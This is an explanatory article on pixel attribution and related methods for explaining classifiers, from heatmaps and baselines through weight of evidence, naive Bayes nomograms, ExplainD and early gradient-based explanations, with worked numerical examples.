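# Pixel attribution: explaining image classifiers by the evidence in their pixels

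## What a pixel attribution is

A pixel attribution is a number that measures how much one pixel of an image counted for or against a classifier's decision. Software computes this number for every pixel and draws the results as a heatmap, a picture with the same layout as the original in which colour represents the number. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual colouring, with red for pixels that raise the score of a class and blue for pixels that lower it. Some tools show only the size of the number and not its sign, so evidence for a class looks the same as evidence against it.

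People want such pictures because most image classifiers are now deep neural networks, and nobody can tell why a network made a decision by reading its millions of internal settings. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) suggests that its method could show a doctor which part of a scan a network's diagnosis rests on. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* lists several names for these pictures, including sensitivity map, saliency map and pixel attribution map. Researchers who study human vision use "saliency map" differently, for a map of the places where people's eyes land first.

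### From pixels to class scores

A digital image is a grid of numbers. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026) describes a colour image as an array with three dimensions: height, width and colour channel. Each pixel holds three numbers, for red, green and blue, which range from 0 to 255 in the common 8-bit format. A greyscale image needs only one number per pixel, with 0 for black and 255 for white. A colour image of just 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers.

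A classifier is a function that takes this array and returns one number for each class it can recognise. That number is the class score, or logit. The simplest classifier multiplies every pixel value by a fixed weight, adds up the products and then adds a constant for the class. A lecture slide from Stanford CS231n (2025), a university course on computer vision, works this through for a greyscale image of four pixels with the values 56, 231, 24 and 2. The weights for "cat" are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0 and the constant is 1.1, so the cat score is

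$$0.2 \times 56 - 0.5 \times 231 + 0.1 \times 24 + 2.0 \times 2 + 1.1 = -96.8.$$

Other weights give scores of 437.9 for "dog" and 60.75 for "ship" (the slide shows 61.95, which leaves out the constant). The classifier outputs the label with the highest score, "dog".

Scores can be any size, positive or negative. Classifiers turn them into probabilities with the softmax, which raises *e* to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of all the results.

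$$p_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

Class scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. If a change to the image lowers the second score from 1 to −1 and leaves the other two the same, the probability of the first class rises to 84 per cent, although its own score has not changed. A heatmap of the probability would therefore mix evidence for one class with evidence against its rivals, so many methods explain the class score instead. Not all methods do this. Sundararajan and Taly's definition, for example, is for a network whose output lies between 0 and 1.

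### What happens inside a network

A neural network computes its scores in layers of units. Like the four-pixel classifier, each unit multiplies its inputs by weights and adds them up with a constant. It then passes the sum through a nonlinear function. The most common one in image networks has been the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which returns the sum if it is positive and 0 if it is not. Without a nonlinear function, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum, with a fixed weight for each pixel. With ReLUs, a pixel's effect depends on which units have positive sums, and therefore on the rest of the image.

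In a convolutional network, each unit takes its inputs from a small window, and the network applies the same weights at every position in the image. This produces a feature map, a grid of responses that is high wherever a certain pattern occurs, such as an edge at some angle. Later layers apply the same operation to the feature maps of earlier layers, while pooling steps shrink the grids, so one position in the last feature maps summarises a large region of the image. A vision transformer instead cuts the image into square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and combines the patches through attention, which gives each patch a weighted average of the information in all the patches.

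The gradient of a class score is a list of slopes, one for each input number. Each slope is how fast the score would change if that number increased slightly and everything else stayed fixed. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute the gradient, applies the chain rule layer by layer from the score back to the input, so a single backward pass gives the slopes for all the pixels. Training uses the same procedure to compute the slopes with respect to the weights.

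### Sensitivity and attribution

People read heatmaps as showing either how the score would change if a pixel changed or how much of the score the pixel accounts for.

If a black pixel has value 0 and weight 2 in a linear score, making it one unit brighter would raise the score by 2, so the score's sensitivity to the pixel is 2. But the pixel's attribution is 0, because it added 2 × 0 = 0 to the score the classifier computed.

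The cat score from the Stanford slide has the same split in it:

| Pixel | Value | Weight (sensitivity) | Weight × value (attribution) |
|---|---|---|---|
| top left | 56 | 0.2 | 11.2 |
| top right | 231 | −0.5 | −115.5 |
| bottom left | 24 | 0.1 | 2.4 |
| bottom right | 2 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

The score is four times as sensitive to the bottom right pixel as to any other. But attribution assigns very little of the low score to that pixel and nearly all of it to the top right one.

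*Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) points out that a sensitivity is measured in units of output per unit of input, and an attribution in units of output. Ancona and Öztireli illustrate the difference with a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years as 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. The person has put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second. The sensitivities, 1.05 and 10, show that the next dollar should go into the second investment. The attributions, 105,000 and 10,000 dollars, show that most of the predicted 115,000 dollars comes from the first.

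The difference is easy to see on photographs. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) compares two heatmaps for a picture of a scooter. The sensitivity map correctly highlights much of the empty street, because it shows where changing the pixels would change the score, and painting motorbike-like shapes on the street would raise it. The attribution map highlights the scooter-like structures that are already in the picture.

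Conversely, an input to a nonlinear network can also have a large attribution when the output is not sensitive to it. Sundararajan and Taly's example is a network with one input, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is 0, yet only the input can have moved the output from 0 to 1. This is called saturation. The feature has already had its full effect, so a small change in it no longer changes the output.

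How much sensitivities and attributions differ in practice depends on the model. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) compares them on a small network that forecasts the three variables of the Lorenz system, a toy model of chaotic flow. Sensitivities had practically no correlation with attributions of the kind in the table above (−0.08 to 0.02). Ignoring the signs raised the correlation to at most 0.35. Some of the disagreement in sign probably comes from the network's inputs, which can be negative and flip the sign of the product. Raw pixel values are never negative, so on images the two would probably differ more in size than in sign. The result suggests that sensitivities and attributions may also differ for image models, but it doesn't measure by how much.

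A gradient can be a better guide than an attribution to how the inputs should change to increase the output. *Explaining El Niño Forecasts with the Average Gradient Outer Product* (2026) gives an example with two inputs, 1 and −1, where the output is in effect the first minus the second. Each input contributes +1, so the attributions are equal and positive, but raising both inputs by the same amount would leave the output unchanged. The gradient, (1, −1), correctly shows that the first input should go up and the second should go down.

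The original papers use these words in other senses. Ancona and colleagues call sensitivities "local" attributions and shares of the output "global" ones, whereas elsewhere "local" usually means that an explanation concerns a single prediction. Sundararajan and colleagues use "Sensitivity" for the rule that if an input and a reference differ in only one feature and their predictions differ, that feature must get a nonzero attribution. Plain gradients break this rule, as the flat network above shows.

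### Baseline and completeness

A pixel's contribution is the difference between the classifier's score and what the score would have been without that pixel. Since a pixel can't simply be left out of an image, its value has to be replaced with one from a reference input called the baseline, which is most often a black image and sometimes a grey or blurred one. Sundararajan and Taly compare this to how people assign blame, where calling something a cause involves considering what would have happened without it. They recommend a baseline with a score near zero, so that the attributions can be read as shares of the score itself.

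Completeness is the property that the attributions sum to the score of the image minus the score of the baseline:

$$\sum_i R_i = S(x) - S(x')$$

Here x is the image, x′ the baseline and Rᵢ the attribution of feature i. This property is also called "summation to delta" and, in game theory, "efficiency". The cat example satisfies it because the four attributions sum to −97.9, which is the image's score of −96.8 minus the 1.1 that a black image would score (the constant alone).

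The table's attributions use an unstated black baseline. If the baseline is instead a mid-grey image, with every pixel at 128, each attribution becomes the weight times the result of subtracting 128 from the pixel's value. The bottom right pixel goes from +4 to 2 × (2 − 128) = −252, so it changes from slight evidence for a cat to the strongest evidence against one. The attributions now sum to −328.3, which still equals the difference between the image's score and the baseline's. Both sets of attributions are complete and correct, even though they disagree about this pixel. A heatmap of attributions therefore means little unless the reader knows the baseline.

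A slope can be computed without choosing a reference value. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) counts this as an advantage of using small local changes to the input, but objects that they cover only infinitesimal changes, when it is more natural to ask what happens if a feature is removed entirely. Answering that question requires a reference value, which is hard to set.

Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how to divide it among the pixels. In a linear model the division is clear, because once the baseline is fixed each term belongs to one pixel. But suppose a score is the product of two features, both equal to 1, with a baseline of 0. Removing either feature lowers the score from 1 to 0, so each seems responsible for the whole point, yet the attributions must sum to 1. Giving each feature half is reasonable. However, a model that adds half of one feature to half of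 the other would get the same attributions, so the two numbers do not show that the features work only together. Ancona and Öztireli point out more generally that one number per feature is too little to express interactions, which are effects of features together that differ from the sum of their separate effects.

### What a heatmap leaves out

A heatmap shows where the evidence is, but not what the network computed from it. *Semiotic Aggregation in Deep Learning* (2021) notes that heatmaps can be extremely similar for very different predictions. For example, the heatmaps for two dog breeds might both highlight the dog's head, without showing which feature of the head is evidence for which breed.

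The textbook chapter uses a photograph of ramen, which a network correctly labels "soup bowl" with a probability of 50 per cent. One method highlights the eggs, the meat and the area around the chopsticks. Another highlights the egg and, for no obvious reason, the upper part of the bowl. Perhaps the network relied on eggs together with chopsticks, or perhaps on the shape of the bowl plus some ingredients. According to the chapter, we do not know. Even if the two maps agreed, they would only narrow down where in the image the evidence lies.

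Bau (2024) explains in *Salience Maps* that deep networks are hard to understand because their computations are long and a single pixel means very little by itself. Heatmaps bypass the long computation by relating the output directly to the input. A separate line of research studies what the units in between respond to.

### The families of method

In an additive model, whose score is a constant plus one term per feature, the terms are the attributions and there is little left to compute. Deep networks need a method, and the main families are these:

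- Gradient methods take the slope of the score at each pixel, either for the image alone or averaged over several versions of it.
- Layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT start from the score at the output (DeepLIFT from its difference from the baseline's score) and divide it among the units of each layer in turn until it reaches the pixels.
- Class activation maps add up the feature maps of a late convolutional layer, each weighted by its importance for the class, into a coarse map of regions.
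- Perturbation methods cover, blur or otherwise alter parts of the image and record how the score responds.
- Shapley values, which come from game theory, average what a feature adds to the score over all the combinations of other features that it could join.

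## Classifiers that add up evidence, and how their decisions were drawn

The cat classifier with four pixels is an additive model because each term of its score depends on only one pixel. Statisticians worked out how to interpret such terms as evidence in the 1940s, and from the 1980s software displayed them to doctors and biologists. Most of that software used named features, such as a patient's age, but the arithmetic is the same for pixels.

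### Weight of evidence

The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 2/3 means odds of 2. New evidence multiplies the odds by a factor that statisticians now call the Bayes factor. Good (1979), in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II*, credits Alan Turing with the name "factor in favour of a hypothesis", which he used in wartime codebreaking. Turing probably didn't invent the Bayes factor. *Did Alan Turing Invent the Bayes factor?* concludes that he worked with simpler likelihood ratios, some time after other statisticians had published on Bayes factors.

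The weight of evidence is the logarithm of this factor. For a hypothesis H and evidence E, with O for odds,

$$W(H:E) = \log \frac{O(H \mid E)}{O(H)} = \log \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}.$$

The second form follows from Bayes' rule and is usually easier to compute. It compares the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true with its probability if the hypothesis is false. The weight is positive when the evidence supports the hypothesis and negative when the evidence counts against it.

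Good's 1985 survey *Weight of Evidence* gives the example of a die that is either fair or loaded to land on six a third of the time. A six is twice as probable with the loaded die, so each six doubles the odds of loading. Any other result is only 4/5 as probable with the loaded die (2/3 against 5/6), so it multiplies the odds by 4/5. Turing measured the weight of evidence in decibans, calculated as ten times the base-10 logarithm of the factor that multiplies the odds. A six adds about 3 decibans, and any other result subtracts about 1. Ten throws with four sixes add up to about 6.2 decibans, which multiplies the odds of loading by about 4.2. Good thought one deciban was about the smallest weight of evidence people can notice.

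Good justifies the logarithm by starting from two requirements. The weight should depend only on the two probabilities of the evidence, and the final probability of the hypothesis should depend only on the weight and the initial probability. Together, these imply that the weight is a function of the Bayes factor. If weights must also add up, the weight must be the logarithm of the Bayes factor, apart from the choice of unit. The change in probability, which some philosophers had proposed as a measure of support, does not meet these requirements. It treats a rise from 1/2 to 3/4 as equal to a rise from 3/4 to 1, although the second reaches certainty.

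With two pieces of evidence, E and F, the rule for adding is

$$W(H: E \text{ and } F) = W(H:E) + W(H:F \mid E),$$

where the last term is the weight of F for someone who already has E. If E and F are independent, both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false, the last term is simply the weight of F by itself. Otherwise the weight of F depends on E, and F has no weight of its own that holds in every case.

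### Naive Bayes

The naive Bayes classifier assumes that all its features are independent of each other within each class. Ridgeway (2025), in the lecture notes *L2 Naïve Bayes Classifier*, explains this with a model that predicts who will reoffend. The model assumes that, among people who reoffend, knowing whether someone faced a violent charge tells you nothing about their employment. The assumption is often false, but the notes describe the classifier as robust to violations.

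Bayes' rule gives the probability of class c for an input x as P(x | c) P(c) / P(x). Dividing this by the same expression for "not c" cancels P(x). Independence then splits the probability of the whole input into a product of one probability per feature, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$\log \frac{P(c \mid x)}{P(\text{not } c \mid x)} = \log \frac{P(c)}{P(\text{not } c)} + \sum_j \log \frac{P(x_j \mid c)}{P(x_j \mid \text{not } c)}.$$

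The first term is the log-odds of the class before the classifier uses any features. Every other term is the weight of evidence of one feature.

*Nomograms for Visualization of Naive Bayesian Classifier* (Možina, Demšar and colleagues, 2004) computes these terms from counts of the people aboard the Titanic. Of 2,201 people, 711 survived and 1,490 died, so the odds of survival were 0.48 and the log-odds were −0.74 (using natural logarithms). In first class, 203 survived and 122 died, so the odds were 1.66. The weight of evidence for "first class" is log(1.66 / 0.48), or about 1.25. The same calculation gives 0.83 for "child". A child in first class therefore has log-odds of −0.74 + 1.25 + 0.83 = 1.34, or a 79 per cent probability of survival.

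If a passenger's class is unknown, naive Bayes leaves that term out. The probabilities of a feature's possible values sum to 1 among the survivors and also among the dead, so the ratio for an unknown value is 1/1, and its logarithm is 0.

### Logistic regression and the linear support vector machine

Naive Bayes is one case of a more general form,

$$g(x) = b + \sum_j f_j(x_j),$$

in which b is a constant and each function f depends on a single feature. Two other common classifiers fit it as well:

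| Classifier | Constant b | Term for feature j | Meaning of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | log-odds before any features | weight of evidence of the feature's value | log-odds of the class |
| Logistic regression | learned constant | learned weight × value | log-odds of the class |
| Linear support vector machine | learned constant | learned weight × value | distance from the boundary between the classes, up to a scale |

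A linear support vector machine is trained to find the flat boundary with the widest margin between the training examples of two classes, usually allowing some errors. The sign of its score gives the class. Its terms add up to the score exactly, as they do in the other two classifiers, but they are not log-odds, so a term of +2 has no direct meaning as a probability. It only shows how much the feature moved the score compared with the other features.

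The training methods also differ, which matters when features are correlated. Naive Bayes computes each feature's term separately, while logistic regression and the support vector machine fit all their weights together.

The term for a feature such as age can be any curve, not just a straight line, as long as it depends on age alone.

### Balance sheets and belief networks

The simplest way to show such a sum is a two-sided table. GLADYS, a system for diagnosing dyspepsia that Spiegelhalter and Knill-Jones described in 1984, used one. According to Suermondt and Cooper (1993), in *An evaluation of explanations of probabilistic inference*, the table showed users which factors contributed to the conclusion and which conflicted with it. Ridgeway still teaches this kind of table, under the name "evidence balance sheet", as a way to make a naive Bayes prediction transparent.

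*A review of explanation methods for Bayesian networks* (Lacave and Díez, 2002) describes how PATHFINDER, an expert system for diagnosing lymph node diseases, helped a pathologist choose between two diseases. For every possible result of a test, it drew a bar proportional to the weight of evidence for one disease over the other, given what the pathologist already knew. The bars showed the pathologist how much the test might help distinguish the two diseases.

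Belief networks, also called Bayesian networks, drop the assumption that all features are independent within a class. They are graphs in which each node is a variable and the links represent direct dependence. *Graphical Explanation in Belief Networks* (Almond, Madigan and Mosurski, 1997) draws the flow of evidence on the graph. Lacave and Díez report that the display varies the colour and thickness of nodes and links according to Good's weight of evidence. A separate balance sheet lists every finding with its importance for the hypothesis.

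This balance sheet depends on the order in which the user enters the findings, because the rule for two pieces of evidence gives the first finding its full weight and each later one only what it adds to those before it. Suppose two findings always occur together and each has a weight of 2 by itself. The one entered first gets 2 and the other gets 0. The total of 2 is correct in either order, but the split depends only on which finding was entered first.

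INSITE, Suermondt and Cooper's own system, instead leaves a finding out and measures how much the conclusion changes. With the two copied findings, leaving out either one changes nothing because the other is still there, so both would look irrelevant. Leaving out both at once would reveal their importance, but checking sets of findings takes a lot of computation because the number of sets doubles with each additional finding.

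### The Evidence Visualizer

In the late 1990s Silicon Graphics sold a data-mining package called MineSet, which included the Evidence Visualizer, an interactive display for naive Bayes. Becker, Kohavi and colleagues describe it in a patent they filed in 1997, *Method, system, and computer program product for visualizing an evidence classifier*.

The display has a row for each feature and a pie chart for each value or range of values. Each slice represents a class, and its size shows how common the value is in that class relative to the others. Equal slices mean the value provides no evidence for one class over another. The height of the pie shows how many training records have that value, so a user can tell whether the slices are based on many records or few.

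One example classifies mushrooms as edible or poisonous. For the colour of the veil, a membrane on the mushroom, the pie for "white" is very tall, with 5,282 records, and its slices are nearly equal. Brown and orange veils point to an edible mushroom and yellow veils to a poisonous one, but few mushrooms have veils of these colours. Odour is much more useful. The software rates its importance at 92 out of 100 and that of every other feature below 48.

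Users can also click on pies to classify a case. Another pie then shows the probability of each class given the selected values. This pie turns grey if two of those values never occur together in any class, such as very narrow and very long petals in a dataset of irises.

When the user selects a class, bars replace the pies. For a slice of size s, "evidence for" the class is −log(1 − s) and "evidence against" it is −log(s). These formulas look unlike Good's, but with two classes the difference between them is

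$$-\log(1-s) + \log(s) = \log \frac{s}{1-s},$$

which is exactly the weight of evidence, since s/(1 − s) is the ratio of the value's probabilities in the two classes. A slice of 0.9 gives 2.30 for the class and 0.11 against it, a difference of 2.20.

A useless value with equal slices still gets a bar of 0.69 in both views. The software therefore has an option to subtract the smallest bar across all classes. With two classes, this removes the bars of useless values and leaves only each remaining value's weight of evidence for the class it favours.

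### Nomograms

A nomogram is a diagram for doing a calculation with a ruler instead of arithmetic. The French mathematician Maurice d'Ocagne invented it in 1891, and doctors later used nomograms to read the probability of a heart attack or the outlook for a cancer patient from a logistic regression. Možina and colleagues adapted the idea to naive Bayes. They draw one horizontal line per feature and place each value along it according to its weight of evidence. To make the weights easier to add, they rescale them so that the largest is 100 points.

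The Titanic counts give these positions:

| Feature | Value | Weight of evidence | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | female | 1.74 | 100 |
| Sex | male | −0.57 | −33 |
| Status | first class | 1.25 | 72 |
| Status | second class | 0.39 | 23 |
| Status | third class | −0.35 | −20 |
| Status | crew | −0.42 | −24 |
| Age | child | 0.83 | 48 |
| Age | adult | −0.05 | −3 |

To use the nomogram, a reader finds each known value, reads its points on the top axis above it, and adds up the points. Two more axes at the bottom convert the total into a probability. A child scores 48 points, which corresponds to a 52 per cent chance of survival. If the child was in first class, the total is 120 points and the chance is about 80 per cent. With no information the total is 0, and the bottom axis shows the survival rate for everyone aboard, 32 per cent.

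The nomogram also shows how the classifier treats people in general. The line for sex is the longest, from −33 to 100, so sex can change the prediction more than status or age. Because the weights are estimates from counts, the nomogram can also include confidence intervals. For a woman in first class, the 95 per cent interval for the probability of survival runs from 0.87 to 0.92.

Možina and colleagues argue that their nomogram is easier to read than the Evidence Visualizer because people judge positions along a line better than the sizes of pie slices or the strength of a colour. They cite visualization research to support this, but did not test the two displays on users. They also concede that a nomogram shows one class at a time, while a pie shows all of them.

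Nomograms for logistic regression usually put the lowest-scoring value of each feature at 0 points. In that layout, "crew" would be at 0 and "first class" at 1.66 instead of 1.25. The constant changes to compensate, so the predictions stay the same. But the reader can no longer see which values are evidence against survival, and has to fill in every feature before reading off a probability.

### ExplainD

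ExplainD, which Poulin and colleagues presented in 2006, is a framework for explaining any classifier that adds up evidence. They implemented it for naive Bayes, logistic regression and linear support vector machines. One of their examples is a diagnosis of heart disease from findings about a patient. ExplainD has five capabilities, which a doctor could use in turn:

- The decision is the predicted class, in this case whether the patient has heart disease.
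- The decision evidence consists of two stacked bars. One piles up the findings that count for the disease and the other piles up those that count against it, so the doctor can see which findings outweighed which.
- Speculation lets the doctor change a finding and see what the classifier would then decide. This is useful if a test result looks doubtful.
- The ranks of evidence order the features by how much they could move the score in any patient, whatever they contributed in this one.
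- The source of evidence leads back from a term to the training data behind it, so that the doctor can judge whether the data support it.

Speculation and the source of evidence let a user look for mistakes in the classifier as well as read its reasons. If a finding counts for the disease when, according to medical knowledge, it should count against it, the training data may contain an error or too few relevant patients. The source of evidence goes beyond an ordinary heatmap, which shows the terms of one prediction but not where they came from.

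ExplainD also ran inside Proteome Analyst, a public website that predicts properties of proteins. Its features are keywords from database entries on similar proteins. In one example, the keyword "inner membrane" contributes +5.44 to the score of a class if present and −1.77 if absent. The difference between the two, 7.21, determines the keyword's rank.

The difference in size between the two numbers is typical of a rare keyword. If they are natural logarithms that compare the class with all other proteins, about 83 per cent of the proteins in the class have the keyword, against fewer than 1 per cent of the rest. Finding the keyword is then very strong evidence for the class, while its absence is weaker evidence against the class because 17 per cent of the proteins in it lack the keyword.

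Users analysed 552,873 proteins with Proteome Analyst in five months. Explanations made up 12 per cent of the pages they viewed, and 38.6 per cent of users opened at least one. This is good evidence of demand, since nobody had to open these pages to get a prediction. But page views can't show whether an explanation helped anyone understand a prediction or find an error.

### Changing a feature and ignoring it

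Another keyword in the protein example, "transmembrane", contributes +2.69 if it is present and −2.16 if it is absent. The protein has this keyword, and there are two ways to measure how much the decision depends on it.

Changing the feature means supposing that the protein lacks the keyword. The score loses the 2.69 and adds the −2.16, so it falls by 4.85, which reverses the decision. Ignoring the feature means supposing that nobody knows whether the keyword applies. The score then loses only the 2.69, and the decision stays the same. The original score was therefore between 2.69 and 4.85 above the threshold.

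Both answers are correct. A biologist who suspects the keyword is wrong should look at the change, while one who wants to know whether the remaining evidence would be enough should ignore the keyword. So "the decision depends on this feature" is true in the first sense and false in the second.

The two differ under naive Bayes because a keyword's absence is also evidence. If its presence supports a class, its absence must count against that class. This follows from a result that Good attributes to Turing: if a hypothesis is false, the Bayes factors in its favour average 1. For example, if the factor in favour of a die being loaded is 2 for a six and 4/5 for any other roll, the average for a fair die is 1/6 × 2 + 5/6 × 4/5 = 1. Because the average is 1, if one possible observation supports the hypothesis, another must count against it.

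Logistic regression has no natural zero of this kind. Suppose we code "transmembrane" as 1 for present and 0 for absent. Its weight is 4.85 and the constant is 2.16 lower, so every protein gets the same score as before. But deleting the term now lowers the score by 4.85 and reverses the decision, because a term of 0 means "absent", not "unknown". If we use +1 and −1 instead, deleting the term lowers the score by about 2.43.

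Even in an additive model, the predictions alone do not determine a feature's contribution, because any amount can move from a term into the constant without changing the scores. The effect of switching the feature, 4.85, is the same under every coding, and so is the range that ExplainD uses for its ranking. A feature's contribution compared with leaving it out depends on the choice of a zero point, which is the same choice as the baseline of a heatmap.

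### Correlated features

These displays show the full, exact sum the classifier computed, but the classifier can still be wrong about the evidence. Naive Bayes calculates each feature's term without considering the other features, so it counts correlated features more than once. With the two copied findings from before, each with a weight of 2, it would add 4 to the log-odds instead of 2.

Možina and colleagues found an example of this in the Titanic data. When they compared their nomogram with one for logistic regression, the only noticeable difference was the position of "crew". Crew members were all adults and mostly men, so "crew" and "male" partly describe the same fact. Naive Bayes subtracts 0.42 for "crew" and 0.57 for "male", which gives a male crew member a 15 per cent chance of survival. But 212 of the 885 crew members survived, or 24 per cent. Since most of the crew were men, the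 men's survival rate was probably much closer to 24 per cent than to 15.

The predicted class is often right anyway, because counting the same evidence twice pushes a score further from zero but in many cases doesn't change its sign. Double counting is a bigger problem for a display of the evidence, which shows the size of each term and of the total. Poulin and colleagues acknowledged it as a limit of explanations based on naive Bayes.

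Logistic regression avoids counting evidence twice because it fits the weights together. If two identical features should have a total weight of 2, the model can give 1 to each, or 2 to one and 0 to the other, and every prediction will be the same. The total is right either way, but the attribution of each copy depends on details of the training. A small term can therefore mean that a feature carries little evidence, or that the weight for its evidence went to another feature.

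ExplainD's developers did not see how to extend it to support vector machines with non-linear kernels. These classifiers compare the whole input with training examples, so their scores generally do not split into one term per feature.

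## First explanations of classifiers that do not add up evidence

From 2008 onwards, researchers published ways to measure each feature's effect on the predictions of non-linear classifiers too. One was to remove the feature and see how the prediction changed, and another was to take the slope of the predicted probability with respect to the feature. The score of one popular type of image classifier turned out to be a sum whose terms could be traced back to the pixels.

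### Removing a feature

Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko proposed in 2008 to compare a prediction with the one the classifier would make if it did not know the feature. Naive Bayes can simply leave out a term, but most classifiers need a value for every feature. Their method therefore tries each possible value of the feature A in turn and averages the predictions, giving more weight to common values:

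$$p(y \mid x \setminus A) \approx \sum_s p(A = a_s)\; p(y \mid x \text{ with } A = a_s).$$

For a numerical feature such as age, the method splits the range into intervals and tries the midpoint of each. It uses only the classifier's predictions, so it works with any type of model.

The naive Bayes classifier for the Titanic gives a child in first class a 79 per cent chance of survival. Changing only the child's status gives 62 per cent for second class, 44 for third class and 42 for the crew. These four groups made up 15, 13, 32 and 40 per cent of the people aboard, so the average is 51 per cent. With p for the original probability and p′ for the average, there are three ways to report the effect of "first class":

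| Measure | Formula | Effect of "first class" |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in probability | p − p′ | 0.29 |
| Difference in information | log p − log p′ | 0.45 |
| Weight of evidence | log(p / (1 − p)) − log(p′ / (1 − p′)) | 1.32 |

The last number is close to 1.25, the term that naive Bayes uses for first class, although the method uses only the classifier's predictions. The two numbers differ because the method weights each status by its share of everyone aboard, whatever the passenger's age. It gives 40 per cent of the weight to the prediction for a child in the crew, although the crew had no children. Predictions for combinations that never occur may be meaningless, but they still affect the average.

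Averaging also solves the zero-point problem in logistic regression. The average depends only on the predictions and how often each value occurs, so it stays the same however the model codes a feature.

*Explanation of Prediction Models with ExplainPrediction* (Robnik-Šikonja, 2018) calls the method EXPLAIN and illustrates it with features that interact. The class is 1 if an odd number of three binary features are 1, and 0 otherwise. A fourth feature is irrelevant. A perfect model predicts class 0 with certainty for an input whose first three features are 1, 0 and 1. Removing any one of these three features lowers the probability to 0.5, so each gets an effect of 0.5, while the irrelevant feature correctly gets 0.

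However, the three effects add up to 1.5. With no features known, the probability would still be 0.5, so there is only 0.5 to explain. The method therefore lacks completeness. Like INSITE, it also misses evidence that another feature duplicates.

Robnik-Šikonja reports that better models produced better explanations in the 2008 tests. This makes sense if a good explanation is one that matches the true pattern in the data. But someone checking a bad model needs to see what that model does, even where it differs from the true pattern.

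### Taking the slope

Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, use the slope of the probability instead. For two classes, their explanation vector at an input x₀ is the gradient of the probability p of the positive class:

$$\eta(x_0) = \nabla p(x)\,\big|_{x = x_0}.$$

The gradient's entries measure how sensitive the prediction is to each input feature, not each feature's share of the prediction. With more than two classes, Baehrens and colleagues take the gradient of the probability that the input does *not* belong to the predicted class, which reverses the signs.

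The explanation can differ from one input to the next. Baehrens and colleagues trained a classifier to separate the iris species *versicolor* from two others, *setosa* and *virginica*. The explanation vectors showed that *setosa* flowers have smaller petals than *versicolor* and that *virginica* flowers have larger ones. A linear model has only one weight for petal size, so it cannot represent both differences.

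The definition requires a probability, but a support vector machine returns only a score,

$$f(x) = b + \sum_i \alpha_i y_i\, k(x_i, x),$$

where the xᵢ are training examples, yᵢ is +1 or −1 for their class, and αᵢ is a learned weight. The kernel k measures how similar the input is to each example. A radial kernel, exp(−w‖xᵢ − x‖²), is 1 when the two are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Far from all the training data, every term in the sum vanishes and the score returns to the constant b.

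This can make the slope of the score point the wrong way. Suppose there is one feature, with a negative example at −1 and a positive example at +1. With equal weights, w = 1 and b = 0, the score is

$$f(x) = e^{-(x-1)^2} - e^{-(x+1)^2}.$$

The score is 0.98 at x = 1 but only 0.37 at x = 2, where its slope is about −0.74. The score falls only because a larger x moves the input away from the positive example. A larger x also moves the input further from the negative example, so it is not evidence for the negative class, even though the negative slope makes it look that way.

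Baehrens and colleagues avoid this by replacing the classifier with a stand-in that does give probabilities, called a Parzen-window classifier. They first label the training points with the classifier's own decisions and put a bell-shaped curve of width σ on each point. The probability of a class at x is then the share of the total height of the curves that comes from points with that label:

$$\hat p(c \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{i:\, g(x_i)=c} k_\sigma(x - x_i)}{\sum_i k_\sigma(x - x_i)}.$$

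Here g(xᵢ) is the label the classifier gave to point i. They choose the σ for which the stand-in disagrees with the classifier on the fewest test points, then take the gradient of the stand-in's probability.

In the example with two points, using curves of the same width as the kernel, the stand-in's probability of the positive class is 1/(1 + e⁻⁴ˣ). This rises everywhere, so its slope always has the right sign. Dividing by the total height fixes the problem because, although both curves shrink far from the data, the positive one makes up more and more of the total. The slope at x = 2 is only 0.0013, since the probability there is already 0.9997.

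The stand-in learns only from the classifier's labels, so two classifiers that assign the same labels get identical explanations, even if their scores differ. The explanation therefore describes the boundary between the classifier's labels but not how the classifier computes its score.

### Digits and molecules

Baehrens and colleagues tested the stand-in on handwritten digits of 16 by 16 pixels. They trained a support vector machine with a radial kernel on 100 images to tell twos from eights. It misclassified 5 per cent of another 100 images, and the stand-in disagreed with it on only 2 per cent of them.

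For many twos, the explanation vector, when drawn as an image, marked the strokes to add and the strokes to remove to make an eight. The researchers checked this by changing each digit step by step in the direction of its vector. Some twos turned into recognisable eights, but some eights never became twos. The vectors were less distinct on the test images than on the training images. Baehrens and colleagues judged these results by eye and did not count how many digits changed class.

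They also tested explanations against established knowledge, using molecules instead of images. The classifier predicted whether a compound causes mutations in the Ames test, a standard laboratory test. They described each of 6,512 compounds by its counts of 142 molecular substructures. The classifier was a Gaussian process, which computes probabilities directly and so needs no stand-in. They trained it on 2,000 compounds and explained its predictions for the other 4,512.

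Chemists already knew that ten of the substructures tend to cause mutations and that five others counteract them. Nine of the ten harmful substructures had mostly positive slopes. When the researchers ranked all 142 by average slope, these nine came near the top, with a mean rank of 19. The tenth ranked 81st, probably because very few compounds contained it. The five protective substructures had a mean rank of 138, almost at the bottom.

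Epoxides, one of the harmful substructures, had slopes just below zero in steroids but positive slopes in almost all other compounds that contained them. Toxicologists had reported in 1983 that epoxides do not make steroids mutagenic. A single ranking of the features for all compounds would have hidden this exception.

The chemical evidence is stronger than the evidence from the digits because the researchers could compare the explanations with facts that nobody had given the classifier. But this comparison tests the classifier and the explanation together, so if a slope had contradicted the chemistry, the researchers could not have known from the slope alone which was wrong.

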